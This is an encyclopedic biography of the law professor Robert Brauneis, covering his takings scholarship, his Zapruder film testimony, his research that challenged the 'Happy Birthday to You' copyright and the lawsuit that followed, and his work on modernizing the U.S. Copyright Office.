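# Robert Brauneis: copyright scholar at George Washington University

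## Education, early practice and the move into copyright

Robert Brauneis is an American legal scholar who holds the Michael J. McKeon chair in intellectual property law at the George Washington University Law School in Washington, D.C. He writes mainly about copyright. People who follow artificial intelligence read him because he published an article in 2025 on copyright and the training of generative AI, and because, according to GW Law's *Robert Brauneis*, he founded and directs DAIL, a database of AI lawsuits. His first articles were about property and the Constitution, and he had taught law for more than a decade before he published one on intellectual property.

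### The copyright terms

Copyright gives the author of a song, book or picture exclusive rights, which cover acts that only the copyright owner may do or permit. The main one is copying the work, and others include adapting it and performing it in public. Reading a book is not one of these acts, so it requires no permission.

An author today owns a copyright from the moment of writing the work down or recording it. Registration is a separate step in which the owner applies to the U.S. Copyright Office, part of the Library of Congress, and the Office makes a record of the claim. Under the stricter Copyright Act of 1909, a copyright expired after a first term of 28 years unless the owner filed for renewal. If nobody renewed the copyright in a song published in 1930, the song entered the public domain in 1958 and anyone could use it. Owners can also transfer copyrights or use them as security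 for loans. Recordation means filing a document about such a deal in the Office's public record, where a later buyer can look it up.

Copyright protects expression but not facts or ideas, so a copy infringes only if it is substantially similar to the earlier work's protected expression. Even then, the copying may be lawful as fair use, a flexible exception under which judges weigh four statutory factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the user took, and the effect on its market. Much of the legal argument over generative AI training is about whether this exception applies. Developers train a generative model by processing many existing works so that it can produce new text, images, music or video. They usually copy the works in the process, and copying is one of the copyright owner's exclusive rights.

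### From philosophy to a law faculty

According to his CV, Brauneis earned an honors degree in philosophy from the University of California, Santa Cruz, in 1982. He graduated magna cum laude in 1989 from Harvard Law School, where he was an editor of the *Harvard Law Review*. From 1989 to 1991 he clerked for Stephen Breyer, then a judge on the federal appeals court in Boston and later a Supreme Court justice. In 1970, as a young professor, Breyer had published a sceptical article, "The Uneasy Case for Copyright". Brauneis revisited it in a 2011 article.

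After Boston, he represented the City of Chicago as an assistant corporation counsel in 1991–92, then clerked for Justice David Souter at the Supreme Court in 1992–93. The Harvard Crimson's *HLS Grads Garner Most Posts* (1992) reported that Harvard Law School graduates held 13 of the 37 clerkships at the Court that year and quoted Brauneis on the value of the experience.

George Washington University hired Brauneis in 1993 as a visiting associate professor for one year. It gave him a regular appointment in 1994, tenure in June 1998, a full professorship in 2010 and the McKeon chair in 2020. Some short biographies say he joined the faculty in August 1994, probably because they count from the regular appointment. He has been away only briefly since, for a visiting professorship at Cardozo Law School in New York in 2009 and a residency at the Copyright Office in 2013–14.

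### Property and the Constitution

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation. This plainly covers a farm seized for a road. It is harder to apply to a regulatory taking, in which the owner keeps the land but a new law restricts its use so heavily that a court treats the law as a seizure. By Brauneis's count, the Supreme Court had found arguably no more than four regulatory takings before 1986, and it found four more in the next ten years. Justices and scholars traced the doctrine to Oliver Wendell Holmes's majority opinion in *Pennsylvania Coal Co. v. Mahon* (1922).

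The dispute was over a house lot whose surface Margaret Mahon's father had bought from the Pennsylvania Coal Company in 1878. The company kept the coal underneath and obtained a waiver of all claims if the ground should sink. In 1921 Pennsylvania passed the Kohler Act, which barred companies from mining anthracite in a way that made the surface collapse under other people's houses, and under streets, schools and hospitals. When the company gave notice that it would mine beneath the Mahons, they sued under the new act. The Supreme Court ruled for the company and struck the act down. Holmes wrote that "if regulation goes too far it will be recognized as a taking."

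Lawyers drew two tests from the *Mahon* opinion. One asks how much of the property's value the regulation destroyed, and the other balances the public's interest against the owner's. In *The foundation of our 'regulatory takings' jurisprudence* (*Yale Law Journal*, 1996), Brauneis argued that both the credit and the blame given to the opinion were largely misplaced. He wrote that the Court did not decide *Mahon* under the Takings Clause, and that the decision was not the first to protect property as abstract rights or economic value, or to make the validity of a restriction depend on whether the government paid.

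On this account, Holmes had worked out a theory of property over decades. He understood property in the constitutional sense as the set of advantages an owner had under existing law. He thought owners could still lose property when the state used its "police power", its general authority to protect health and safety. He also denied that some "vested" rights were different in kind from the rest and so beyond the legislature's reach. Legislatures could change property law in small steps without paying owners, but had to compensate them for a radical break with the principles of existing law. The question in *Mahon* was therefore how far the Kohler Act departed from Pennsylvania's settled law, which let a buyer sign away the right to have the surface supported. The fall in the value of the company's coal was at most part of that inquiry.

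The opinion gives this reading some support. Holmes called the loss of value "one fact for consideration", and he warned that without limits on the police power "the contract and due process clauses are gone", naming two clauses other than the one for which the case became famous. But the opinion is short, and a scholar who wants a full theory from it has to draw on Holmes's other writings. William Treanor, then at Fordham, also drew on them in *Jam for Justice Holmes* (1998). He agreed that the usual reading was wrong and that Holmes had rejected the Court's fixed categories, but he thought Holmes had replaced them with a balancing test weighted in favor of the government, and that courts which followed it would protect owners less in most situations. Brauneis replied in the same volume of the *Georgetown Law Journal*. In his own article, he had been more guarded about the present day, raising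 whether judges could feasibly apply Holmes's theory now, and whether they should, as questions to consider before anyone revived it.

His next long article, "The First Constitutional Tort" (1999), was a history of the court remedies available to owners whose property the government took. The majority in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Knick v. Township of Scott* (2019) relied on it. At the founding, owners usually had no way to sue for compensation. Until the 1870s, an owner typically sued the official or company responsible for trespass. An owner who won could recover for past harm and have the government removed from the land, but could not collect the land's full value. State courts then began to allow suits for that value. The majority offered this history in support of its holding that an owner has a federal claim as soon as the government takes property without paying, and need not go through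 state procedures first. However, it described the history as context and rested the holding mainly on the Court's earlier decisions.

Brauneis also wrote friend-of-the-court briefs to the Supreme Court, mostly for associations of state and local governments. He wrote the first in 1996 for the National League of Cities and others, who backed the planning agency in *Suitum v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency*, a regulatory takings case. The Court ruled for the landowner, holding that her claim was ready for a court to hear. He later wrote briefs for the National Conference of State Legislatures and the Council of State Governments. He sat on the advisory board of the State and Local Legal Center from 1995 to 2002.

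### The Zapruder film

In April 1997 this expertise brought him before the Assassination Records Review Board, a federal body gathering records of President Kennedy's murder. The board wanted to know whether the government could keep the original film that Abraham Zapruder, a bystander, had shot in Dallas in 1963. Zapruder's family company owned the film, and the National Archives was storing it. The board's *List of Witnesses* (1997) lists Brauneis as a teacher of property law. The board's staff (1997) had drafted eleven questions for him, including whether there were precedents for taking a historical artifact and how much taking the film would cost taxpayers.

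Brauneis (1997), in *Testimony of Robert Braneis*, a transcript whose title misspells his name, began by setting aside the constitutional question. Congress may use eminent domain, the power to force a sale, to take a reel of film as well as land, so long as it pays. He found it harder to decide whether Congress had used that power, or given it to the board, in the Kennedy records act of 1992, which he thought was "a close call".

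In favor of a taking, the act required agencies to pass on every assassination record in their possession, and the film was in a government archive. The act's main purpose was full disclosure, and leaving out the best-known record would have done little to serve it. Against a taking, the act exempted records that donors had given under restrictive deeds. The film's storage agreement was not strictly a deed, but it reserved even more to the owners, who could take the film back at any time. Congress had also budgeted nothing for compensation, although it had provided for payment in the statute when it seized President Nixon's tapes and papers. Courts presume that a legislature that means to use eminent domain will make that clear, so evenly balanced evidence would probably count against a taking.

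Under questioning, he agreed that one could read the act as having already taken the film, which would leave the board nothing to decide. One member called this reading a very interesting new idea.

Copyright came up only at the end, when the chairman asked about price. Brauneis answered that the measure was fair market value, which might have two parts, one for the strip of film as an object and one for rights such as the copyright. He knew of no case in which the government had taken an object and left the copyright with its owner, but he saw nothing odd in taking the film and leaving the copyright with the family, because copyright law treats ownership of a work and ownership of the physical object as separate matters. Buying a painting, for example, does not give the buyer the right to print posters of it.

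The original became public property on August 1, 1998, under the 1992 act, according to the Department of Justice. Three arbitrators were to decide what the government owed. The Department of Justice chose one, the former owners chose another, and those two picked the chairman. Brauneis had not recommended either course to the board.

### The intellectual property program and Munich

His briefs and publications suggest that he moved into intellectual property during the 2000s. In 2001 he wrote his first brief for a group of intellectual property professors, in a patent case between the drug makers Eli Lilly and Barr. In 2002 he became co-director of the law school's Intellectual Property Law Program. His first article in the field, on place names as trademarks, appeared in 2006. His first articles on copyright followed in 2009, including the study of "Happy Birthday to You" that made him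 known outside universities.

The program he took over grew out of a master's degree in patent law that George Washington set up in 1895, according to GW Law. The university added copyright, trademark and internet law over the following century. Co-directing the program is largely administrative. He and his fellow director, now John Whealan, plan the curriculum and hire the practicing lawyers and others who teach part-time. They also organize talks, advise students, run advisory board meetings and edit the newsletter and website.

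Brauneis also founded a summer program in Munich and still co-directs it. According to GW Law, students now spend two and a half weeks there, choose two of four short electives, and take a required course that includes visits to places such as BMW and the European Patent Office. Twenty to thirty students have usually attended.

His part in the Munich Intellectual Property Law Center (MIPLC), a separate body, was more limited at the start. The center is a joint venture of George Washington, the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition, the University of Augsburg and the Technical University of Munich. In its own history, MIPLC credits Gerhard Schricker of the Max Planck Institute with the idea, and his successor Joseph Straus and Barbara Bludau of the Max Planck Society with carrying it out. It also thanks two people from George Washington, the dean, Michael Young, and the patent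 scholar Martin Adelman. Brauneis has helped run the center as a member of its four-person managing board since it opened in March 2003. Thirteen students graduated from the first one-year master's class in 2004, and the class of 2022–23 had 29, from 15 countries.

The University of Augsburg gave Brauneis an honorary doctorate at the center's graduation ceremony in November 2023. According to his CV, the degree recognized his "contributions to copyright law and German-American legal dialogue". Augsburg professor Thomas Möllers gave the speech in his honor and used the birthday song to make the audience laugh (MIPLC, 2023).

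### Textbook, Restatement and technology center

Brauneis and his colleague Roger Schechter wrote *Copyright Law: A Contemporary Approach* (2012; second edition 2018), a casebook built around edited court decisions. From 2018 to 2025 he was also an adviser on the American Law Institute's Restatement of copyright. Advisers comment on drafts. The institute is a private body of judges, practicing lawyers and professors, and its Restatements set out the law of a field in an orderly form. Courts often cite them but are not bound by them.

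His newest post is as co-director of the law school's Center for Law and Technology, which he has held since 2024. The center is known as the Bernard Center, after Eugene and Barbara Bernard (his CV spells it "Barnard"). Kellogg (2024), in *Pushing the Frontiers of IP & Tech Law*, reported that the Bernards' bequest would bring the school more than $15 million. Brauneis told her that he used to tell his students that the most interesting time in copyright law was the early and middle 1990s, when the internet was new, but that he now expected the arrival of generative AI to surpass it. He also teaches a seminar on law and artificial intelligence. GW Law's *GW Center for Law & Technology* lists the privacy scholar Daniel Solove as the other faculty co-director. The center covers privacy and data security as well as intellectual property and AI, and it has started a student-edited *Journal of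 Law and Technology*, which Brauneis helps to advise.

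## Copyright history: "Happy Birthday to You" and other studies

In *Eldred v. Ashcroft* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a law that added 20 years to existing copyrights. In his dissent, Justice Breyer gave "Happy Birthday to You" as an example of excessive protection, describing it as "copyrighted after litigation in 1935". Brauneis, his former clerk, searched federal court records for that litigation and found no sign that any court had ruled on who owned the song.

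Brauneis (2009) concluded in *Copyright and the World's Most Popular Song* that "Happy Birthday to You" was "almost certainly no longer under copyright". At the time, the music publisher Warner/Chappell, which claimed the song through its subsidiary Summy-Birchard, was collecting about $2 million a year and expected to continue until 2030. Brauneis had posted a draft in March 2008. He also posted online more than 200 unpublished documents from six archives, including court filings, probate records and copyright registrations.

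### A song for kindergarten

Brauneis described the tune of "Happy Birthday to You" as the deliberate work of two sisters, Mildred and Patty Hill, whereas the usual story is that two kindergarten teachers stumbled on it or borrowed it from folk music. Mildred was a composer with dozens of published songs, and Brauneis was reasonably certain that she never taught kindergarten. Her younger sister Patty did, in Louisville, Kentucky, and later became a professor at Columbia University's Teachers College. They began writing children's songs together in 1889. Patty later testified that she tried each draft on her pupils in the morning. If the notes were out of their range, the sisters changed the song that night and she tested it again the next day. "Good Morning to All" was one of their first songs, and the Chicago publisher Clayton F. Summy printed it in *Song Stories for the Kindergarten* in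 1893. Patty also taught the songs to trainee teachers and told them never to put the songs in print. Brauneis took this as a sign that the sisters understood copyright and meant to keep it.

Kembrew McLeod, a professor at the University of Iowa, had written that the melody was nearly identical to several older ones, including "Happy Greeting to All" and "Good Night to You All", both from 1858. Brauneis compared the scores and posted recordings. He agreed that some of the words were similar, since the older songs also repeat a simple greeting, but he found the tunes quite different. "Happy Greeting to All" starts on a high note and dips, with dotted notes and triplets that are hard for small children. "Good Night to You All" is a three-part round whose first two parts match the rhythm of "Good Morning to All" but not the melody. "A Happy New Year" was in some ways the closest, but its quick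 notes make it harder to sing. The Hills' tune stays within one octave and uses only half and quarter notes.

Brauneis made this comparison as a lawyer, not a musicologist, and said he would have to revise his view if an earlier transcription of the tune turned up. The comparison still weakens the folk-song story, but it was little help to Warner/Chappell because the copyright in the melody had expired in 1949. According to WIPO (2016), the United Nations agency for intellectual property, the company conceded this and claimed only the words.

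### Who wrote the words

Copyright law treats the 1893 song, the same tune with birthday words, and a piano arrangement of that tune and those words as separate works, each with its own term. Under the 1909 Act, state law protected a work while it was unpublished. The 28-year first term began when the owner published the work with a proper copyright notice. Congress later lengthened the renewal term, so a song first published in 1935 could stay under copyright for 95 years, until 2030.

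Warner/Chappell's claim was therefore valid only if one or both sisters had written the birthday words, nobody had printed them with the owners' permission before 1935, and the Summy company had then published them properly. This would have been an unusual history, since the public had been singing the words for decades. On December 6, 1935, Summy registered two versions with words, one arranged by its employee Preston Ware Orem and the other by a Mrs. R. R. Forman.

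The lawsuits of the period settled none of this. In 1934 a third sister, Jessica Hill, sued the producer of *As Thousands Cheer*, a Broadway musical by Irving Berlin and Moss Hart in which the cast sang the song in a scene about John D. Rockefeller's birthday. She sued only over the use of the tune, and the court dismissed the case in 1938 because nobody was pursuing it. Brauneis found three other suits, none of which reached a final judgment: against a broadcaster in 1935, the Summy company in 1942, and a seller of singing telegrams in 1943.

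In a sworn statement for the 1934 case, Patty Hill said that her school sang "Happy Birthday to You" at every birthday celebration. When the lawyer then asked whether she had written "the words for this particular tune", she said she had. Brauneis took that answer to refer to the morning greeting, and concluded that she had never claimed under oath to have written the birthday words.

He thought the other evidence was also thin. Songbooks had printed the birthday words since 1912 without naming an author. The Summy company editions he located credited only Mildred until 1950, and a songbook the company sold in 1957 listed the words as traditional. An edition crediting both sisters with words and music appeared only later, probably in the 1960s. The family's complaint in the 1942 suit alleged that Patty wrote the words, but the family was seeking royalties, and the complaint came about fifty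 years after the event. If neither sister wrote the words, Warner/Chappell had no rights to them, because its claim came only through the Hills.

### Notice and renewal

Even if the sisters were the authors, the copyright notice on the 1935 sheet music may have carried the wrong name, the Summy company's. Brauneis thought that Jessica Hill had only licensed the song to the company for royalties, partly because she kept suing over the tune in her own name. At the time, courts held that a notice in a licensee's name forfeited the copyright, which is how the composer of "The Caissons Go Rolling Along" lost his song in the 1940s. Appeals courts became more lenient from 1970, so an argument that might well have succeeded during the song's first 28 years was much weaker by the time Brauneis wrote.

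He considered the renewal a more serious problem. The first term ended in December 1963. A year earlier, the company, by then called Summy-Birchard, had applied to renew the two versions with words. It claimed only what Orem and Forman had contributed as its employees, and nobody believes that either of them wrote the familiar birthday words. Taken at face value, the applications renewed only two arrangements and an extra verse, and let the song itself enter the public domain.

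The company's best answer was that courts often forgive honest mistakes in copyright filings. In *Baron v. Leo Feist* (1949), a federal appeals court let a suit over a melody proceed even though the registration application had not identified the melody's true composer. Brauneis replied that *Baron* concerned a first-term registration, which an owner needed in order to sue but could file again, whereas renewal was a condition of keeping the copyright. He also suggested reasons the company might have preferred to be vague. For example, it had no copy of the 1935 Orem version to deposit, and the Library of Congress could not find one either. Still, he accepted that a modern court might be inclined to overlook the failure.

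### Four lessons

Brauneis drew four lessons from the song. One was that arguments from anecdotes can mislead even when they contain no false statement. People who hear that "Happy Birthday to You" is under copyright until 2030 tend to be indignant because they assume it is an old folk song. He wanted lawyers, journalists and scholars to check whether such stories were true and typical before using them. He applied the same caution to his own example, saying that its other lessons would matter for copyright policy only if the song was not an outlier.

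Brauneis also examined the barriers to challenging a copyright. The song's income came from tens of thousands of payers and went to very few recipients. Most of the payers bought blanket licenses from ASCAP, a society that collects performance fees for millions of songs. Their fees would have been the same without "Happy Birthday to You", so they probably had no standing to sue. A film producer with an individual license had a better legal case but little reason to bring it. A producer who won would have freed the song for everyone at their own expense and, under a rule that Brauneis took from patent law, would not have recovered fees paid before the suit. Summy-Birchard was also unlikely to sue, because one defeat could end its income from the song.

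Brauneis suspected that other works were in the same position. Volunteers had found a 1945 pamphlet containing "This Land Is Your Land", which suggested that the song's publisher had filed its renewal 11 years too late. The publisher did not admit this and was still collecting money for the song. Brauneis expected his article to make little difference to the income from "Happy Birthday to You", because filmmakers need insurance and insurers would not be satisfied with a song that was almost certainly in the public domain.

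He also asked what should happen when copyright owners fail to enforce their rights. Someone who openly uses another person's land for long enough can acquire a right to it, but copyright law gave no comparable right to publishers who had printed the birthday words for more than twenty years without any action from the Hills. Brauneis thought this mattered less when the first term was 28 years and an owner had to file to renew it. Now that a copyright can last 120 years, he thought the law might need a similar rule. Courts could base one on copyright's three-year limit for filing lawsuits, but he expected them to find three years too short, and he doubted that Congress would act.

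The last lesson was about records. In the 1942 suit, the Hill family's foundation had alleged that a 1907 edition of "Good Morning to All" included the words to "Happy Birthday to You". If it did, and the sisters had written those words, the copyright would have ended in 1982. Brauneis guessed that the edition did not include them, but could not check because the Library of Congress no longer had the copy deposited with the registration. He returned to the Copyright Office's records in later work for the Office.

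### The case against Warner/Chappell

In 2013 the filmmaker Jennifer Nelson was planning a documentary about the song. She sued after being told that she must license it, according to Managing IP's *Judge rules Warner/Chappell doesn’t hold rights to “Happy Birthday”*. Her production company had paid $1,500 for a license. The musician Rupa Marya, who had paid $455 according to the complaint in *Rupa Marya v. Warner Chappell Music Inc*, also sued, and the court combined the cases. The plaintiffs also wanted to represent other licensees and recover millions of dollars in fees. A class action let many people with small claims share one lawsuit, which was one way around the problem Brauneis had described.

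Writers on the case often say that it grew out of Brauneis's research. The court record overlapped with his archive, and the judge studied Patty Hill's deposition, the 1942 pleadings and the 1935 registrations, all of which Brauneis had discussed. But the judge's analysis does not cite him. After the ruling, Warner/Chappell's lawyers filed his article, *Copyright and the World's Most Popular Song*, as an exhibit when they opposed the plaintiffs' request to amend their complaint. They may have wanted to show that doubts about the copyright had been public for years.

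On September 22, 2015, in *Rupa Marya v. Warner/Chappell Music, Inc.*, Judge George King of the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California placed the burden of proving ownership on Warner/Chappell, although it was the defendant. A registration certificate would normally have created a presumption that the company's copyright was valid. King refused to apply the presumption, for much the same reason that Brauneis had given. The 1935 certificate named Orem as the author of the new material, and nobody thought that Orem had written the words.

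King could not decide without a trial who had written the birthday words. Unlike Brauneis, he understood Patty Hill's deposition as a claim that she had written them, but he thought a jury could reasonably disbelieve her. Books had printed the words without crediting her since 1911, a year before Brauneis's first dated example.

King also could not decide whether the Hills had lost their rights before 1935. The plaintiffs had found a 1922 songbook, not mentioned in Brauneis's article, that printed the song with the Summy company's "special permission". If the sisters had authorized that edition and it lacked a proper notice, they had forfeited the copyright, but no direct evidence showed that they had authorized it. *Time* had also reported in 1934 that Patty had long ago resigned herself to the song's being common property. Brauneis had given this report little weight because it did not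 quote her directly. King agreed that it was not conclusive, but thought a jury could treat it as evidence that she had abandoned her rights.

The case depended instead on whether the Hills had ever transferred the rights to the words to the Summy company. Jessica Hill had made an agreement with the company in 1934 and 1935, but nobody could produce it. Only the 1942 pleadings described it, and in them both sides said it covered piano arrangements. "Obviously, pianos do not sing," King wrote. He also reasoned that if Jessica had granted the right to perform the words, the family would have had no reason to accuse the company of secretly licensing the song to film and stage producers.

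That left the 1944 settlement of the family's suit, in which the Hills assigned 11 registered copyrights to the company, including those from 1935. King found Warner/Chappell's reliance on it circular. The 1935 registrations could have included the words only if the sisters had already allowed the company to publish and register them, and no evidence showed that they had. The company's later conduct did not support the claim either. It brought three infringement suits after 1944, which Brauneis had missed, and asserted no right in the words in any of them. King ruled for the plaintiffs on this point alone.

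Brauneis had come close to the same argument. He too thought that Jessica had not transferred the words in 1935, and he had noticed the same problem in the papers for a 1939 sale. The Summy company had bought a deceased brother's share of "Good Morning to All" for $25 in a private sale approved by a probate court. The documents listed only older registrations, so Brauneis concluded that the share did not include the birthday version. But he described the 1944 papers as "very thorough" and thought that they gave the company part of the rights to that version. King read them more literally, and Warner/Chappell lost. King did not rule on the defective renewal, which Brauneis had considered the strongest objection, or on the name in the copyright notice.

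Judge King decided only that Warner/Chappell did not own the words, which left open whether someone else did. Popular accounts therefore go too far when they say that Brauneis's evidence proved the copyright invalid. The law firm Akin Gump's *Happy Birthday to All* also goes too far in saying that the case had put the song in the public domain. Berkeley Technology Law Journal (2015) wrote that the ruling had the effect of "invalidating" the company's copyright, which is a fair description of the company's position but not of the song's. Brauneis had shown only that a copyright earning millions was open to challenge, using documents that anyone could check, and the judge rejected the registration on grounds very similar to his.

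The Association for Childhood Education International, a charity that had inherited the Hills' royalties, asked to join the case as a possible owner of the copyright. The plaintiffs planned to seek refunds and class-action status, according to Bloomberg Law's *Warner/Chappell Not Owner of ‘Happy Birthday’ Lyrics* (2015). The parties settled before trial. Warner/Chappell and the charity gave up their claims to the song, and Warner/Chappell agreed to pay $14 million to resolve the licensees' claims. King approved the settlement in June 2016, and the song has been free to use in the United States since then. The settlement let past licensees recover some of their money, which Brauneis had not expected from a successful challenge, but no court decided whether they were entitled to it.

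### News and the fine arts

In another historical article, "The Transformation of Originality in the Progressive-Era Debate over Copyright in News" (2009), Brauneis argued that American law had not always excluded facts from copyright, and that this exclusion took hold in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, partly through a dispute about news. The first federal copyright act, in 1790, covered maps, charts and books, many of which people bought for the information in them. The telegraph later allowed newspapers to copy a distant rival's reports within hours. In 1884, publishers asked Congress for a short-term exclusive right in news, without success. In *International News Service v. Associated Press* (1918), the Supreme Court treated the news itself as outside copyright but stopped one agency from taking another's fresh reports on the ground of unfair competition.

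In his 2021 article, "Understanding Copyright's First Encounter with the Fine Arts", Brauneis used the legislative history of the Copyright Act of 1870 to explain how Congress came to bring the fine arts into copyright. Earlier acts had protected engravings and other prints and, from 1865, photographs. The 1870 act added paintings, drawings, statues, and models or designs for works of fine art. Sculptors could already seek design patents for busts and statues under an 1842 law. Congress rewrote patent and copyright law together in 1870 and left statues eligible for both design patents and copyright.

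## Research and advice for the U.S. Copyright Office

In September 2013, Maria Pallante, then the Register of Copyrights (the head of the Copyright Office), named Brauneis the first Abraham L. Kaminstein Scholar in Residence. Kaminstein was Register from 1960 to 1971. The U.S. Copyright Office (2013) described the program as a way for the Register to bring in established academics for projects useful to both sides. Brauneis had complained about missing records four years earlier, in the song article.

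Brauneis held the post in the 2013–14 academic year, while on sabbatical from George Washington, and continued some of the research into 2015. He was a guest researcher, not an official, and the Office was free to ignore his advice. But he did not work independently of the Office. He credited Pallante as the driving force behind his main project, and the Office's general counsel and other senior staff commented on his draft.

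### Why owners record documents

If a composer sells a song to one publisher and later sells it again to another, Section 205 of the Copyright Act determines which publisher owns it. The first publisher has one month to record its purchase, or two months if the parties signed abroad. If the first publisher misses the deadline, the second can win by recording first, as long as it bought in good faith and had no notice of the earlier sale. A properly recorded document counts as notice to everyone, including people who never looked at the records. Lenders also depend on these records, because courts have required them to record a security interest in a registered copyright to protect it against other creditors.

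Congress first provided for recordation in 1870. In *Transforming Document Recordation at the United States Copyright Office*, Brauneis (2014) wrote that the work had changed surprisingly little since then. In 1870, clerks copied each document by hand into a bound volume and wrote index entries at the front. By 2014, the Office scanned the documents and kept the index in an online database, but it still accepted documents only on paper, and its staff still made the index by reading each one and transcribing selected details.

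Brauneis began by asking the system's users what they wanted. The Office published his questions in January 2014 and received 24 written comments. In March, 48 people, most representing organizations, took part in roundtables at the UCLA, Stanford and Columbia law schools. He also built a database from about 8.5 million catalog records, covering every recorded document in the electronic catalog as of March 2013. Some kinds of document were very rare. For example, he found only four of the statements that artists can record about works installed in buildings. But security interests had become more common, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Recordation and Reengineering*.

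### One contract, two systems

In 2014, a publisher that had bought 300 songs and wanted to record the contract with the Copyright Office would probably have mailed the signed paper to Washington. If the publisher enclosed the Office's optional cover sheet, the mail staff sent the contract straight to the accounts section. Otherwise, it might wait until someone identified it. The accounts section checked that the publisher had paid the basic fee but did not count the songs.

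A recordation specialist did that later, while checking that the contract was signed, complete, legible and about copyright. If something was wrong, the Office wrote to the publisher. Otherwise the specialist entered the details in the catalog, including all 300 titles. Staff then marked and scanned the contract and sent it back with a certificate. In testimony printed in the House Judiciary Committee's *U.S. Copyright Office* (2015), Keith Kupferschmid of the Software & Information Industry Association said the Office took 12 to 18 months to enter the data. In the meantime, a buyer who searched the catalog for one of the songs would not have found the sale.

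Under the system Brauneis proposed, the publisher could upload the contract, which could be signed electronically. The publisher would supply the index information itself, sending titles and registration numbers in bulk, and a web form would check the entries. The publisher would also certify under oath that the contract met the requirements, so the Office would have less to screen. The Office would return an electronic certificate and put the contract in a public online repository, though Brauneis had to consider how to keep personal and financial details out of public view.

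The main change was to have the people who submitted documents index them, which would reduce the Copyright Office's cost for each document. Brauneis assumed that recordation would have to pay for itself through fees, and he thought the record became more useful as it included more transactions. A higher fee would let the Office examine and index each document more carefully, but some owners would then choose not to record their documents, which could leave the record less complete.

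Brauneis wanted senders to bear the risk of their own mistakes. Under his proposal, a recorded document would count as notice to later buyers only if the catalog information was also accurate. If the publisher left a song off its list, someone who later bought that song in good faith could end up owning it. This would give senders a strong reason to check their entries. It would do less for a filmmaker who only wants to find a song's owner and ask for a license, since a careless entry would still mislead the filmmaker.

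Brauneis made nine main recommendations, the last for new legal incentives to record. He also wanted the Office's records to work with outside databases and services. He believed the Office could carry out his recommendations under existing law, but he advised Congress to amend the Copyright Act to clarify some points.

The Office slowly adopted several of these ideas. In 2017 it changed its rules to accept electronic signatures and to rely on index information that senders supply and certify. It began testing an online system with a limited group in 2020 and opened it to the public in August 2022, more than seven years after the report. Paper remained an option, as he had proposed.

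### Registrations as data

The Office's catalog also lists registrations, which Brauneis used to study American culture. Each one records a work, such as a song, book or computer program, that someone paid to register. He presented some of this research in November 2015 in the Christopher A. Meyer Memorial Lecture at George Washington. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Robert Brauneis to Deliver Christopher A. Meyer Memorial Lecture* (2015), his subject was American cultural production from 1978 to 2012, measured through registrations.

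In 2018 Brauneis and Dotan Oliar of the University of Virginia published "An Empirical Study of the Race, Ethnicity, Gender, and Age of Copyright Registrants". The registration form does not ask about race or gender, so they estimated both from authors' names. They calculated age from the birth years that applicants had given. About two-thirds of the authors were men, and racial and ethnic groups differed in the kinds of work they registered.

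Estimates based on names can be reasonable for large groups but wrong about many individuals because, for example, Black and white Americans often share surnames. The study also covers only people who registered. Authors who expect to license their work or sue over it have more reason to pay the fee, so a difference between groups may partly reflect who registers rather than who creates.

### Money and computers

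On February 26, 2015, eight weeks after finishing the recordation report, Brauneis testified before the House Judiciary Committee. The other three witnesses represented the software association and two lawyers' associations. All four agreed that the Copyright Office's structure did not suit its work. The Office's budget had fallen by more than 7 percent since 2010, and 48 of the 180 positions in its registration program were vacant. When the chairman, Bob Goodlatte, asked what to modernize first, the others gave three different answers. He asked Brauneis to break the tie, and Brauneis chose recordation, adding that he had just written a report on it.

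Brauneis told the committee that information technology had made the Office's routine work capital-intensive. Good systems needed large investments over several years, but the Office could not save up for them. He asked Congress to let the Office charge fees that covered future investment and keep the money in a reserve fund. He also asked it not to adjust the Office's appropriation each year in a way that used up the fund.

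Brauneis thought that taxpayers and copyright owners should share the cost, and that the Office should give more attention to charging different users different fees. A uniform fee has to be low enough for a songwriter who may never earn anything from a song, so a film studio pays very little for a registration that may be worth far more. He argued this in a 2017 paper, "Properly Funding the Copyright Office: The Case for Significantly Differentiated Fees". At the hearing, Nancy Mertzel of the American Intellectual Property Law Association agreed that the idea was worth exploring. Lisa Dunner of the American Bar Association's intellectual property section called higher fees a slippery slope and preferred a larger appropriation.

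Brauneis did not think money alone would be enough, because the Library of Congress ran the Office's computers. The Library's main work is to preserve and share culture, while people doing copyright deals need information quickly. As an example, Dunner said that during a government shutdown the Library's technology department took the Office's website offline, and the Register needed days to get it back. Brauneis suggested giving the Office control of the part of the Library's technology budget already spent on the Office, which would cost nothing extra overall.

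### Which branch of government?

His last subject was constitutional law, the field where he began. The Office had long advised Congress on copyright, and people assumed it could do so independently because it and the Library belonged to the legislative branch. But the Office also carries out the law by registering claims and writing rules. Under the Constitution's Appointments Clause, the President must appoint officials who do such work, though a court or the head of a department may also appoint lower-ranking officers.

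Litigants had used this point to challenge the Office and the copyright royalty judges, who set the rates for certain licenses. In the main decisions, *Eltra v. Ringer* (1978) and *Intercollegiate Broadcasting System v. Copyright Royalty Board* (2012), the courts upheld the system by treating the Librarian of Congress, whom the President nominates and the Senate confirms, as the head of an executive department. Brauneis reasoned that the Librarian was therefore as answerable to the President as any cabinet member and had to be able to remove the Register at will. The President had already told Congress that he was asserting control over the Librarian's power to move resources between the Office and the rest of the Library.

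Brauneis recommended separating the Copyright Office from the Library of Congress. He said Congress could keep control of the Library's other work, including the Congressional Research Service, and could let one of its own members or committees choose the Librarian, but it had to put the Office's executive functions in an executive agency. He favored an independent agency, which could continue to advise Congress without first clearing its advice with the President. He gave advice on orphan works, whose owners are hard to identify or find, as an example of what was worth protecting. The Office understood that problem because it dealt with old copyright records every day.

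In a written response to the hearing, Pallante (2015) cited what Brauneis had called the Office's "constitutional predicament" and also supported an independent agency. She wanted the President to appoint its head with the Senate's consent. Her agreement helped the proposal politically but is weak evidence that he was right, because she had sponsored his residency and the change would have given her office more autonomy.

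### The case for staying in the Library

Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, was glad that the Register answered to the Librarian of Congress. In 2010 the Register had recommended against renewing an exception that let blind people use text-to-speech software on e-books. Nobody had opposed the exception in the public comments, and the Librarian overruled the Register. Lofgren also criticized the Office for failing to renew an exception for unlocking cell phones, which Congress then had to restore. This second example does little to support the Library's case, since the Librarian had the final say on that exception too.

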